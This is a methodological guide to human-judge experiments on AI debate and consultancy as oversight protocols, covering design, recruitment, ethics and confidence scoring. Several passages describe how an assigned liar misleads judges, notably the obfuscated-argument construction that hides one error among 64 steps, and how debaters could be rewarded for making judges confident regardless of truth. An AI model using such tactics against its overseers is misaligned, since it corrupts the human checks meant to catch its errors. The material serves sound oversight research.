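Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate, whereas Rahman and colleagues had each judge complete an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates. Repeated judging reduces the number of participants needed. Michael and colleagues obtained 413 sessions from 19 participants; one session per person would have required 413 judges.

The choice also affects what kind of judge the results describe. Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after every session so that the judges would learn from their mistakes, because the aim was to see how well debate works with people who are good at it. Participants who judge only once are novices. Both kinds of judge are worth studying, but if one study uses experienced judges and another uses novices, a difference in their results may be due more to the judges' experience than to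 the protocols.

Random assignment prevents the groups from differing systematically at the start. If judges could choose their own condition, the confident ones might prefer questioning a consultant, and the experiment would then compare confident people with cautious ones. Questions need random assignment too, because a protocol that happens to get the easy ones will look better. Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four conditions, which varied whether they saw arguments for both answers or none and whether they were offered a bonus for good answers. Every participant contributed to both comparisons, so the researchers didn't need to recruit a separate sample for each.

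Counterbalancing controls for order effects. Carro and colleagues produced 100 debates and then swapped the order of the arguments in each, making 200, so that a preference for whichever side came first would cancel out. They also had the debaters write simultaneously in every round, because an earlier study had found that judges can favour the second speaker. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous writing only for the opening statements. The speeches after that alternated, which made them easier to follow but gave one debater the last word.

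When judges see more than one protocol, researchers should also balance the order of protocols. Half the judges might start with a debate and half with a consultancy, and each question should appear equally often under each protocol. This cancels the effects of ordinary practice and fatigue, but it works less well if one protocol changes how people approach the other. Someone who has just judged three debates about leases may have learned to ask a consultant for the clause that the other side would quote. A judge who began with consultancies would not think to ask for it. If the results depend on which protocol came first, the researchers may have to rely on each judge's first sessions, so they should recruit enough judges to make that possible.

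Carro and colleagues did without a no-help group by using each judge's answer before the debate as the comparison. But people can change their answers when asked again, even if they have learned nothing. The debate group that improved had started below chance, so if some of its members had been guessing, a second guess alone would have brought the group closer to 50%. This may explain part of the gain, but not the rise above 50%. The consultancy group started near 50% and could not have benefited in the same way. Researchers could measure the effect by having a small group answer twice, with unrelated reading in between.

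In the model study, Michael and colleagues began collecting human debates in February 2023, but developed the consultancy comparison only in June and added the GPT-4 debaters in July. Collection ended in August. All the consultancies and AI sessions therefore came late, when the group of participants had changed and those who remained had months of practice. If practice makes people better judges in general, the late start helped consultancy, and debate's real advantage is larger than ten points. If practice makes people better at lying about stories, or if judges had learned habits that work only in debates, the late start hurt consultancy and the advantage is smaller. The advantage remained after an adjustment for which judges took part, but that adjustment cannot separate a judge's skill from the date. Michael and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute it to limits on engineering,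 staff and foresight, which most teams will recognise. Teams can avoid this timing problem by having every condition ready before the main study begins and mixing the conditions throughout. A team that must add a condition late should run more sessions of the old one alongside it.

### Piloting

Many design faults become visible only when someone tries the experiment. In Irving and Askell's computer-science trial, the question was whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal (roughly, whether algorithms that flip coins can efficiently solve anything that ordinary algorithms can't). The lay judge misread the question and sided with the liar. The debaters had written most of the transcript with little input from the layperson present, which was a sensible precaution against tells but meant that nobody noticed the mistake. In the second trial, the team let a judge ask questions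 but still showed the finished transcript to new laypeople, which kept most of the protection against tells.

Michael and colleagues found something similar when they piloted their own study on themselves. Without comments from the judge, debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, where people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. Debaters in the pilots also did not always fill longer character limits and sometimes could not make a coherent case within shorter ones. The project took almost a year from the first pilots to the final results.

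Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI went further and made piloting their main method. They had planned to show transcripts to many online workers and compare debate with two baselines. The workers hurried, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Even these judges were often wrong. The team stopped measuring small differences and instead aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Whenever debates failed, the team looked for the cause, changed the rules and tried again. If debates began to succeed, the team planned to use harder questions and offer rewards for breaking the rules.

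A fixed target is quick to check and suits a pilot well, but it is a stricter standard than beating a comparison condition. Michael and colleagues' human debates did significantly better than consultancy but would still have missed the target.

The OpenAI team first found that dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and that the honest side had no way to make them answer in a free-form debate. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds, each of which took up one disputed claim from the round before. This exposed a second problem, ambiguity. In one debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with its air, or only the ice that remains. The displacement of the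 remaining ice does increase, but that alone doesn't make the water spill over. The liar meant the ice alone when the opponent challenged the increase, and the whole iceberg when the opponent challenged the spill. It was very hard to explain this switch to a lay judge in 250 characters.

The proposed remedy was cross-examination, and the team devised substitutes for it that people could carry out. In one, if a debater's answer about an earlier statement surprises the opponent, both debaters return to that statement and replay the debate from there. In another, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers in the debater's place. Both methods are slow, and the first relies on a debater whose job is to deceive acting in good faith.

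The last fault, the obfuscated argument, had no remedy. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how a liar can build one for a false claim, F. The liar picks a related claim, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these steps is wrong, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The liar can then support each step in the same way, which gives four steps with one error, then eight. After six rounds there are 64 steps and still only one error, so a judge who checks a step at random has a 1 in 64 chance of finding it. The honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a liar can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

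Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debaters could quote the story, and a few quotations were usually enough to decide a question, so the liar had little room to build a long chain of plausible steps. Because quotations can settle the questions, unread stories are convenient for comparing protocols but unlikely to expose debate's weakness to obfuscated arguments. A team that wants to know whether debate can withstand a determined liar should pilot it on questions like the iceberg one, where the argument is long and the judge has no simple fact to look up.

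## Recruiting, screening, training and protecting participants

Once a task works in a pilot, the team needs people to judge it. The team can train a small group and have each person take part many times, or recruit hundreds of strangers online and have most of them take part once.

### A few trained judges or many strangers

Michael and colleagues trained 19 participants, all of whom worked for New York University at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. They took turns as debaters and judges, so the judges knew from practice how someone defends a false answer. The researchers could ask them to work at set times each week, so a debater did not have to wait days for a reply.

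This produced some very good judges. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of the difference between judges must be luck, since 154 debates were shared among 19 people, or about eight each.

The drawback is that few people resemble the members of a university debate team. The group also developed its own habits. Nobody told the judges to punish lies heavily, but they usually decided against a debater caught in an obvious one. A different group might be more forgiving, and lying would then be a more effective strategy.

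Another problem is that nearly a third of the participants were researchers running the study. A judge can always see whether one expert or two are arguing, so a researcher who judges knows the condition and may try a little harder in the one they expect to work better. A team that has to use its own members could let them debate but not judge, or report the results with and without their verdicts.

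Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 strangers through Prolific and kept 507. They accepted people whose first language was English and who had a 95% approval rating from earlier studies. These participants had no stake in whether debate worked. One of the researchers coordinated the group discussions but kept to neutral prompts written in advance. The drawback of this approach is that the judges are less skilled, since each participant judged only once.

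Which kind of participant is better depends on the purpose. An AI developer could employ the same raters for months and train them, and such raters might resemble the New York group more than a panel. A trained group is therefore a good choice for testing whether a protocol can work at all. Researchers can then use a panel to test whether it still works for people who have never taken part in a debate.

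### From 650 candidates to 68 judges

Rahman and colleagues combined the two approaches by recruiting from a panel, screening heavily and using the same judges repeatedly. They wanted to know whether debate helps people with firm opinions about COVID-19, so they needed equal numbers of judges who accepted the scientific consensus and judges who rejected it.

The researchers used Prolific's filters to find English speakers in the United States who had declared themselves for or against COVID-19 vaccines. This left 39,736 eligible people, of whom 650 completed a survey about their background, their politics and their views on vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. The researchers shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, while keeping a demographic balance. They then cut the list to 68 by removing people who had answered too quickly or not thoroughly enough. Half of these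 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics, defined as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

In each session, a judge decided whether a claim was true, spent three rounds interacting with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then answered again. The judge had to write at least 50 characters in every round. A session took about 11 minutes. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the three rounds.

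| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The screening produced groups with opposite beliefs, but their initial accuracy differed by only two to four points. Someone can reject vaccines and still judge correctly whether talking spreads droplets. So although the study tests people with strong opinions, it doesn't really test people who are usually wrong.

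Debate ended 15.2 points ahead of consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead among sceptics. The lead among sceptics could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups. If the groups do differ, the overall lead of ten points depends on the researchers' choice to split the judges evenly between them. With the same results in each group, the lead would be about 13 points in a population that was four-fifths mainstream. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, Rahman and colleagues give a range of 4 to 10% across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with the COVID-19 result at the top.

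Researchers can reweight groups to correct for an unrepresentative mix of beliefs, but not for selection on effort. The screening removed about nine in ten candidates, many of them for hasty or unclear answers, and people who answer a survey carefully probably read debates carefully too. It also removed everyone with moderate or mixed opinions. To learn inexpensively how much this matters, researchers could invite a random twenty or thirty of the rejected candidates to judge as well, and compare their accuracy with that of the accepted judges.

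A second round of selection affected the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had better judges, who also had more practice. Accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher than before the consultancies, so these judges did not know much more about COVID-19. But the researchers had selected them for how well they dealt with arguments, which would affect only their answers after the debates. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice. Until someone does this, the ten-point lead is probably best read as an overestimate of debate's own effect.

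### Checks, practice and dropout

An attention check tests whether a participant is reading. In the lease case, it could be a question about which appliance broke. To check comprehension of the task, researchers might ask whether each expert chose a side or had to defend an assigned one. The comprehension check matters more, because a judge who thinks both experts are sincere is doing a different task from the one the researchers intended. Participants should take it before the debate, and those who fail should be able to reread the instructions and try again. Prolific's policies require this second chance.

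Checks that come after the debate must not hint at the answer. Carro and colleagues asked about a detail of the topic that neither side disputed. Researchers also have to decide what to do with people who fail a check. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) describes a survey with three attention checks in which two people missed one each. The researchers found their other answers coherent and kept both people in the sample. That seems fair to someone who slipped once, but in an experiment the team should write down its rule before it sees any verdicts. Otherwise it could unintentionally keep careless participants whose verdicts support its hypothesis and drop those whose verdicts don't.

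A practice round lets people learn the software and make their first mistakes on a question that doesn't count. Revealing the answer afterwards is particularly useful, because a novice may not believe that a confident expert would lie until it has happened to them. Researchers should give everyone the same practice before assigning them to a protocol, because if only the debate group practises, any advantage it has may come from the practice.

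Dropout can bias a comparison even when participants were randomly assigned. Suppose 100 people start each condition. Ninety finish the debate, and 63 of them (70%) are right. Consultancy takes longer, so only 70 finish it, and 42 of them (60%) are right. Debate leads by ten points among those who finished. If everyone who left would have guessed and been right half the time, debate would lead by 11 points. But if all 30 who left the consultancy would have been right and all ten who left the debate would have been wrong, consultancy would lead by 72% to 63%. The last case is extreme, but readers can't judge how far the true result might lie in that direction if a study reports only the people who finished.

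Exclusions can have the same effect. Carro and colleagues left about a quarter of their recruits out of the results. They removed some at random to balance true and false starting beliefs, which only made the sample smaller. They removed others for failing the attention check or finishing too quickly, after those people had already seen a debate or a consultancy. A duller protocol could therefore have looked better because more of its inattentive judges were removed. Teams should report how many people started, finished and failed checks in each condition, and should do as much screening as possible before assigning people to conditions.

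### Participants who use chatbots

A participant at home can paste the debate into a chatbot and choose the answer it recommends. The study then measures the chatbot's judgement instead of the participant's, without the researchers knowing. The temptation is greatest when the answer is public knowledge, as it was in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, who told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books.

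How often participants use chatbots depends heavily on the platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Their software recorded typing, copying and pasting. They suspected participants of using a chatbot if they copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted using AI. By this measure, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk used a chatbot. Both groups had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating alone is little protection.

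Other evidence suggests that AI use is low on Prolific. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of respondents said they used AI to write or choose answers in their work there, and 73% said they didn't use it at all. These self-reports may understate AI use, since nobody in Xu and Malkin's Prolific samples admitted using it, including the people whose copying and pasting suggested they had.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a preprint that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey suppliers as probably not written by a person, compared with about 16% of 400 on MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector it used. The detector made no mistakes in a test on 249 surveys of known origin, but outside researchers cannot check it, and at least one has objected for that reason.

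Chatbot use at a rate of 8% distorts results only slightly. Suppose people are right 58% of the time after a debate and a chatbot would be right 90% of the time. With 8% chatbot use, researchers would measure an accuracy of about 61%. At MTurk's rate, they would measure 85%, and nearly all the correct answers would come from the chatbot.

Software agents that complete a whole survey unaided could become a bigger problem. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks in 6,000 trials. The usual checks therefore can't stop a good agent, though it would also need an account with a believable history before a platform let it take part. *Mission Possible* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with online participants and people in a laboratory, and found high-quality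 data on some platforms but not others. One of its checks used a video, and *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that recruited about 500 people through Prolific, cites the result.

The table compares the main defences. The figures for the video come from Celebi and colleagues, and the rest come from Xu and Malkin.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | None of 50 suspected on Prolific, against 4 of 50 without the request |
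| Recording copying and pasting | Caught 89.5% of those who admitted using AI |
| Blocking copying and pasting | On MTurk, at least 27.5% may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers |
| Removing the fastest participants | Suspected users tended to be slower, with a median of 10 minutes against 6 |
| Written comprehension question | 67.4% of suspected users passed, against 90.9% of others |
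| Attention check in a video | 98% of Prolific participants passed, against 17% of AI agents |

The difference made by asking people not to use AI could be due to chance, but the request is easy to add. Blocking the clipboard seems to have led some people to type rubbish. The comprehension result is surprising because Xu and Malkin found that chatbots answered the question easily. They suspect that people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. An AI agent that completed the whole survey would probably pass the comprehension question.

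A judging study mostly records clicks, which leave less evidence of chatbot use than written answers do. The team can ask for a sentence or two explaining each verdict, and record whether anyone copies the text of the debate, but it still won't know for certain who used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm their suspicions, so they paid everyone. A sensible policy is to pay everyone too, and to report the main result both with and without the suspicious sessions.

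Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting in two stages, with a broad first study and then a main study open only to people who gave good data in the first. Rahman and colleagues screened participants in much the same way. Two-stage recruitment should keep out many careless participants and chatbot users, but it also produces the narrower sample described above. Teams should test their defences again for each new study, because the tools participants can use keep changing. Xu and Malkin, for example, collected their data before browser agents were widely available. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the preprint, told Retraction Watch he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

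### Pay and a sample budget

Michael and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of score, which gave participants no reason to hurry, and used leaderboards to encourage them to do well. Panel studies usually pay a fixed sum based on how long the task is expected to take, so a person who finishes in half that time doubles their hourly rate. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to slow down, but also to ask a chatbot. *Generative Gap Filling* paid about $12 an hour and raffled two $100 gift cards among those who answered correctly, which fixed the cost of the bonus in advance. The basic pay should be fair without any bonus, because a judge who faces a skilful liar may miss the bonus through no fault of their own.

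Pay should also be the same in every condition. Carro and colleagues ran their conditions as separate surveys and adjusted the rates as they learned how long the tasks took. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the debate group whose accuracy improved. Nobody knows whether the better-paid judges read more carefully, but a team can avoid this problem by timing every condition in the pilot and then setting one hourly rate.

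The following example budget compares the recruitment strategies. Suppose a team wants 400 usable verdicts, language models do all the arguing, and each session takes 20 minutes. Panel participants earn $16 an hour, the rate in Rahman and colleagues' screening survey. The platform charges an additional fee of a third of that pay, as it did for Rahman and colleagues under an academic plan. Fees change and companies may pay more, so a real budget should use the current price list.

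The three options then differ as follows:

- For the one-off panel, the team recruits 540 people to end up with 400, roughly the rate of loss in Carro and colleagues' study.
- For the screened panel, it first surveys 650 people for $1,973, as Rahman and colleagues did, and then pays for 450 sessions.
- For the trained group, 20 people judge 20 debates each and receive five hours of training and feedback, at $24 an hour. The team employs them directly, so there is no platform fee.

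| Option | Hours of judging and training | Pay | Platform fee | Screening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off panel | 180 | $2,880 | $960 | none | $3,840 |
| Screened panel | 150 | $2,400 | $800 | $1,973 | $5,173 |
| Trained group | 233 | $5,600 | none | none | $5,600 |

These totals leave out payroll taxes and the researchers' own time, which will often cost more than the participants. The differences are small enough that the team should choose between the options based on the research question. The trained group is affordable only because the debaters are models. Using two human debaters in every session would add about 267 hours, or $6,400, not counting the time spent reading the stories. Four hundred verdicts from 20 people also provide less information than 400 verdicts from 400 people, which affects how many verdicts the team needs.

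### Ethics review, consent and data protection

Before recruiting anyone, a team should find out who has to approve the study. In an ethics review, a committee independent of the researchers examines the risks to participants and what the researchers will tell them. American universities call this committee an institutional review board. Rahman and colleagues obtained ethics approval.

University researchers almost always need to apply for ethics review. In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule covers federally funded research with human subjects, and many universities apply similar standards to other such research. The rule exempts some brief and harmless experiments on consenting adults. An experiment involving deception can be exempt only if participants have agreed beforehand that the researchers may mislead them. The university normally decides whether a study is exempt,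 so researchers still have to submit it.

The Common Rule generally does not apply to research that an AI company funds itself. The company can still hire an independent review board or work with a university that will review the study. It may need to explain its choice later, because the NeurIPS conference asks authors whether they obtained ethics approval for research on people.

US government agencies that have adopted the Common Rule must follow it in their own research. They also generally need clearance from the White House budget office, which can take months, before asking ten or more members of the public the same questions. In the UK, government social researchers follow their profession's ethics guidance, and departments arrange their own reviews.

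Data protection law applies to all three kinds of organisation. European and UK law gives extra protection to information about health and political opinions, and a study of beliefs about vaccines may well collect both. A participant's platform ID counts as personal data if someone can link it to a person. The team should store these IDs separately from the answers, delete the link between them when it is no longer needed, and check participants' written explanations for identifying details before publishing them.

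Defences against chatbots increase the amount of data a study collects. Xu and Malkin told participants in the consent form that they would record IP addresses, clicks, mouse movements and everything people typed. A team should also tell participants before they consent if it will send their details to another company, for example by copying them into personas for a commercial model, as Rahman and colleagues did.

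Consent is harder when a study depends on people not knowing something. A judge can't know in advance which expert is lying, but researchers can explain in the consent form that some arguments will be false and that they will give the right answers afterwards. This doesn't compromise the experiment, since a judge who hears two experts contradict each other already knows that one must be wrong. Carro and colleagues withheld more in their group discussions by not telling participants whether they would be talking to people or to language models. They had good reason to, because people may treat a machine's opinion differently, but participants should learn the truth when the session ends.

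### Debriefing after false health claims

Debriefing means telling participants after a study what it was about and correcting any false impression it gave them. Debriefing matters most when the false impression could affect someone's health.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o real misinformation from the web to quote when it argued for a wrong answer, which made the arguments realistic and more dangerous. In 140 of the consultancies, it argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Only 49.3% of these judges kept the right answer, so about 71 sessions ended with someone newly mistaken about COVID-19. One claim was that pregnant women with the virus are at greater risk of severe illness. A consultant assigned to dispute it would try to talk the judge out of a belief that might protect them or someone they know. The published description of the sessions does not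 mention a debriefing.

Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every session, which also served as a debriefing. In a one-off study, revealing the answer after the final verdict doesn't affect the results. When people judge repeatedly, immediate feedback changes how they judge later, and a team that doesn't want this can withhold the answers until the last session. It then has to send them through the platform to anyone who drops out.

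A debriefing that only lists the right answers may not be enough to correct false beliefs. Psychologists have often found that misinformation keeps influencing people after they have accepted a correction, and that an explanation works better than a bare denial. The debriefing should explain what was wrong with the AI's argument, link to a health authority, and disclose that the researchers told the AI to defend the false claim. The team can test the debriefing in the pilot by asking participants the same questions again afterwards. If participants still believe a false health claim, the team should rewrite the debriefing or drop the claim from the study.

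## Eliciting answers and confidence from judges

A study that records only whether each verdict was right leaves out much of the information its judges could provide. With another minute or two of each judge's time, researchers can also learn what the judge believed before the session, how sure they were at each stage, how long they took and why they decided as they did.

### What to record

The most useful thing to ask judges for, besides their answer, is a probability. "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the landlord must pay?" has a definite meaning, because answers that judges give an 80% chance should be right about 80% of the time. "How confident are you?" is vaguer. Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident), and there is no way to tell whether 70 on that scale is too high for a judge who is right 60% of the time. Rahman and colleagues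 also asked for confidence from 0 to 100, and counted ratings up to 40 as low. If a rating of 30 on a true-or-false claim were a probability, it would mean that the judge thought their own answer was probably wrong, but some of these judges presumably meant that they were guessing.

Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities at the start and again in every round. In one debate about why a spy had sold arms to Cuban agents, the judge gave the correct answer (he wanted scapegoats) a 50% chance at the start, 30% after the opening statements, 60% a round later and 99% at the end. The judge would have been wrong if they had stopped after the first round, but the first and last figures alone would suggest that they were steadily persuaded.

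Software can easily log how long a judge spends on each page, but the times are hard to interpret because a long pause can mean that the judge was thinking carefully or that they took a phone call. Even careful thought isn't always worth the time, since AISI points out that people should ideally decide both very easy and very hard cases quickly. Its agenda lists as an open question whether giving raters longer to reflect would improve training, given that they would produce fewer judgements.

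Written reasons help researchers tell a sound verdict from a lucky one. They can also help researchers select judges. Khan and colleagues chose theirs partly on the quality of their explanations, and so avoided using the correct answers to pick the people they would later test. The feedback form in Michael and colleagues' study asked judges to explain their success or failure after they had seen the correct answer, when it is easy to remember having had doubts. A team should ask for a sentence or two before revealing the answer, and can ask again afterwards.

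### Asking for an answer before the session

Asking judges for an answer beforehand lets researchers see how each judge's answer changes. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy group, accuracy barely moved, but 34 of the 80 participants changed their answer, 18 from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Looking only at overall accuracy could therefore lead a reader to underestimate the consultant's influence. In the debate group whose accuracy improved, 19 of 92 participants changed from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong.

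This also makes the estimate more precise, because stable differences in what people know cancel out. By a rough calculation, the 16-point improvement in that debate group has a margin of error of about 10 points. With two separate groups of 92, one answering without a debate and the other after one, the margin would have been about 14 points. Matching the paired design's precision would have taken about 200 people in each group.

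Recording judges' initial confidence also lets researchers see whom a protocol helps. In Rahman and colleagues' study, among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with strong confidence. Carro and colleagues found gains about four points larger among less confident judges, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, debate is least likely to correct judges who are confident in a wrong answer.

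Asking judges for an answer before the debate risks committing them to it. Someone who has just typed that the tenant must pay may read the debate looking for reasons to have been right, which would make debate seem less effective than it would be with a fresh judge. Participants also learn from the first question which point to watch for. Rahman and colleagues' judges still changed their answers in 24% to 38% of sessions, depending on the protocol and the judges' beliefs, but nobody knows how many more would have changed if they hadn't answered first. The problem hardly arises when judges haven't read the story being debated, because they start at 50% and have no initial answer to defend.

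A team can measure the effect of the first question by leaving it out for a random subset of judges in each condition. If final answers are about as accurate with and without it, the question is probably harmless. Alternatively, a separate group can answer without help, as in the model experiments of Kenton and colleagues. This keeps judges from committing to an early answer, but it needs more participants and can't show who changed their mind.

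### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Judges who report probabilities need a reason to report what they really believe. Suppose a judge's score were simply the probability they gave to the correct answer. A judge who is 80% sure would expect 0.68 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming to be certain, so the score would encourage exaggeration. A proper scoring rule is one under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Michael and colleagues used

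S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the session. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. The table shows what a judge who is 80% sure of an answer can expect from different reports, before the time penalty.

| Reported probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
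|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.79 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

The judge does best by reporting 80%. Claiming 99% instead gains only 0.31 when the judge is right and loses 4.32 when they are wrong. The time penalty doesn't change this, because it is already fixed when the judge reports a final probability.

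The penalty is meant to make the judge consider whether another round is worthwhile. Suppose a judge is 90% confident and thinks one more round has an 80% chance of raising this to 95% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 70%. The round would improve the expected score by about 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 penalty. Debaters were scored similarly, based on the probability the judge gave to their answer, but without a time penalty, which would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

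A judge who has no idea which answer is right, gives each 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute the consultancy score to the time penalty, but the penalty can't fully explain it. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average, which lowered scores by about 0.2, so judges would still have scored about −1.04 without the penalty. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, and would have scored −0.83 before the penalty if they had reported 74% confidence in every session. Their probabilities were therefore a worse guide to how far to trust each verdict than a constant 74% would have been, because a few very confident mistakes lost more points than all the confident correct verdicts gained.

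### Do judges respond to the score?

The mathematics of the scoring rule assumes that judges want the highest average score. Michael and colleagues paid participants by the hour, so the only reward for a high score was a place on the leaderboard. But their interface made the rule easy to follow, with a bar chart showing the score the judge would get if one answer or the other were correct.

A leaderboard doesn't quite reward honesty, because getting the highest average and getting the highest rank can call for different strategies. Suppose two judges are each 80% sure of their answers in five debates. The honest one reports 80% and can average at best −0.32. The other reports 99% each time and has a one-in-three chance of getting all five right, which would give an average of −0.01 and a higher rank. The gamble is much worse over 22 sessions, roughly the average per participant in the study,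 because the chance of a perfect record falls below 1%. A leaderboard is therefore tolerable for a trained group but a bad idea when people judge only a few times.

The judges' behaviour suggests that the scoring rule had a limited effect. Michael and colleagues set the penalty low enough that a judge who was 90% confident should usually have continued, yet a quarter of the mistakes in human debates came from judges who had stopped after a single round. The researchers suspect that they had not allowed for the effort of reading another round. In consultancies, judges instead continued for several rounds when they would have scored better by giving up immediately. In feedback sessions, the group did discuss ending uninformative AI debates early with low confidence, so at least some participants were thinking about the rule.

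None of this shows what would have happened without a score, or with money attached to it. A team could test this by randomly assigning judges to either a bonus that depends on the score or a flat payment of the same average size. For novices, the instructions probably matter more than the scoring formula. They should state plainly that reporting honest probabilities earns the most on average, and include an example of how much a judge loses by being confidently wrong.

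### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely judges' stated confidence matches how often they are right. Researchers usually summarise it with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate ECE, they sort judgements into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgements in its bin. Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts on lease questions.

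| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |
| 65% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 5 points |
| 75% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 5 points |
| 85% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 5 points |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points |

Seventy verdicts have a gap of 5 points and thirty have a gap of 15, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.08. Comparing only the overall averages would have hidden this miscalibration. The judges were 76% confident on average and 74% accurate, a gap of just 2 points, because underconfidence in the first three rows nearly cancels overconfidence in the last two.

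Michael and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 for final judgements in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. Some of this error is noise. By a rough calculation, even perfectly calibrated judges would have an ECE of about 0.06 for debate and 0.07 for consultancy with samples of this size. Chance error of that size explains little of the difference between debate and consultancy.

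In all four conditions, judges were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure. In human debates, those who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. The disputed official answers may explain part of this gap. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Rahman and colleagues also found that overconfidence was greatest when judges were more than 80% sure, under both protocols.

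Judges can have a low ECE without being useful. If two answers are equally likely to be correct, a judge who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives the researchers no information. Michael and colleagues saw a milder case of this. When they included the probabilities from every round, debates between AI systems had the lowest ECE, apparently because judges so often stayed between 50% and 60%.

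It is therefore better to report a proper score as well, since it improves only when judges are both informed and honest about their uncertainty. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so they did better than always saying 50% only after debate. The debate score probably looks better than it should because of how the researchers selected judges for the debates, and both scores are less exact than they look because the confidence scale was ambiguous. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less than the logarithmic score does, since the penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1. This makes it safer for novices who type 100% without much thought.

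### Confidence as a filter

If confident verdicts are more often right, a developer could train on those and discard the rest. Carro and colleagues tested this on pooled judgements from their debate and deliberation experiments. Overall accuracy was 61.3%. It was 74.0% for judgements with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with at least 85, which made up 27.6% of the pool. The judgements below 85 must have been right only about 56% of the time, so a developer would lose little by dropping them. Khan and colleagues had earlier found that debate beat consultancy at every confidence threshold they tried.

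The filter helps most when mistakes are random. Suppose 100 people judge the same question with these accuracies and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of all 100 would be wrong about 1% of the time, and a vote of only the 28 most confident would be wrong about 0.2% of the time, so adding the other 72 would make the result less accurate. Those 72 verdicts would still cost money. At the $9.60 per verdict of the one-off panel budgeted earlier, each verdict that survives the filter costs about $35.

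Judges' mistakes in debates are unlikely to be independent, because the judges all read the same misleading argument. A quarter of the retained verdicts were wrong, and if the same kind of argument caused many of these errors, collecting more verdicts would only teach the model to use it. Training could also make the filter worse, because a debater rewarded only for confident verdicts has a reason to make judges confident whether or not they are right, and confidence can rise even after a misleading session. The filter may also favour easy questions, whereas scalable oversight is meant for hard ones. A developer should therefore keep checking filtered verdicts against known answers as the debaters improve.

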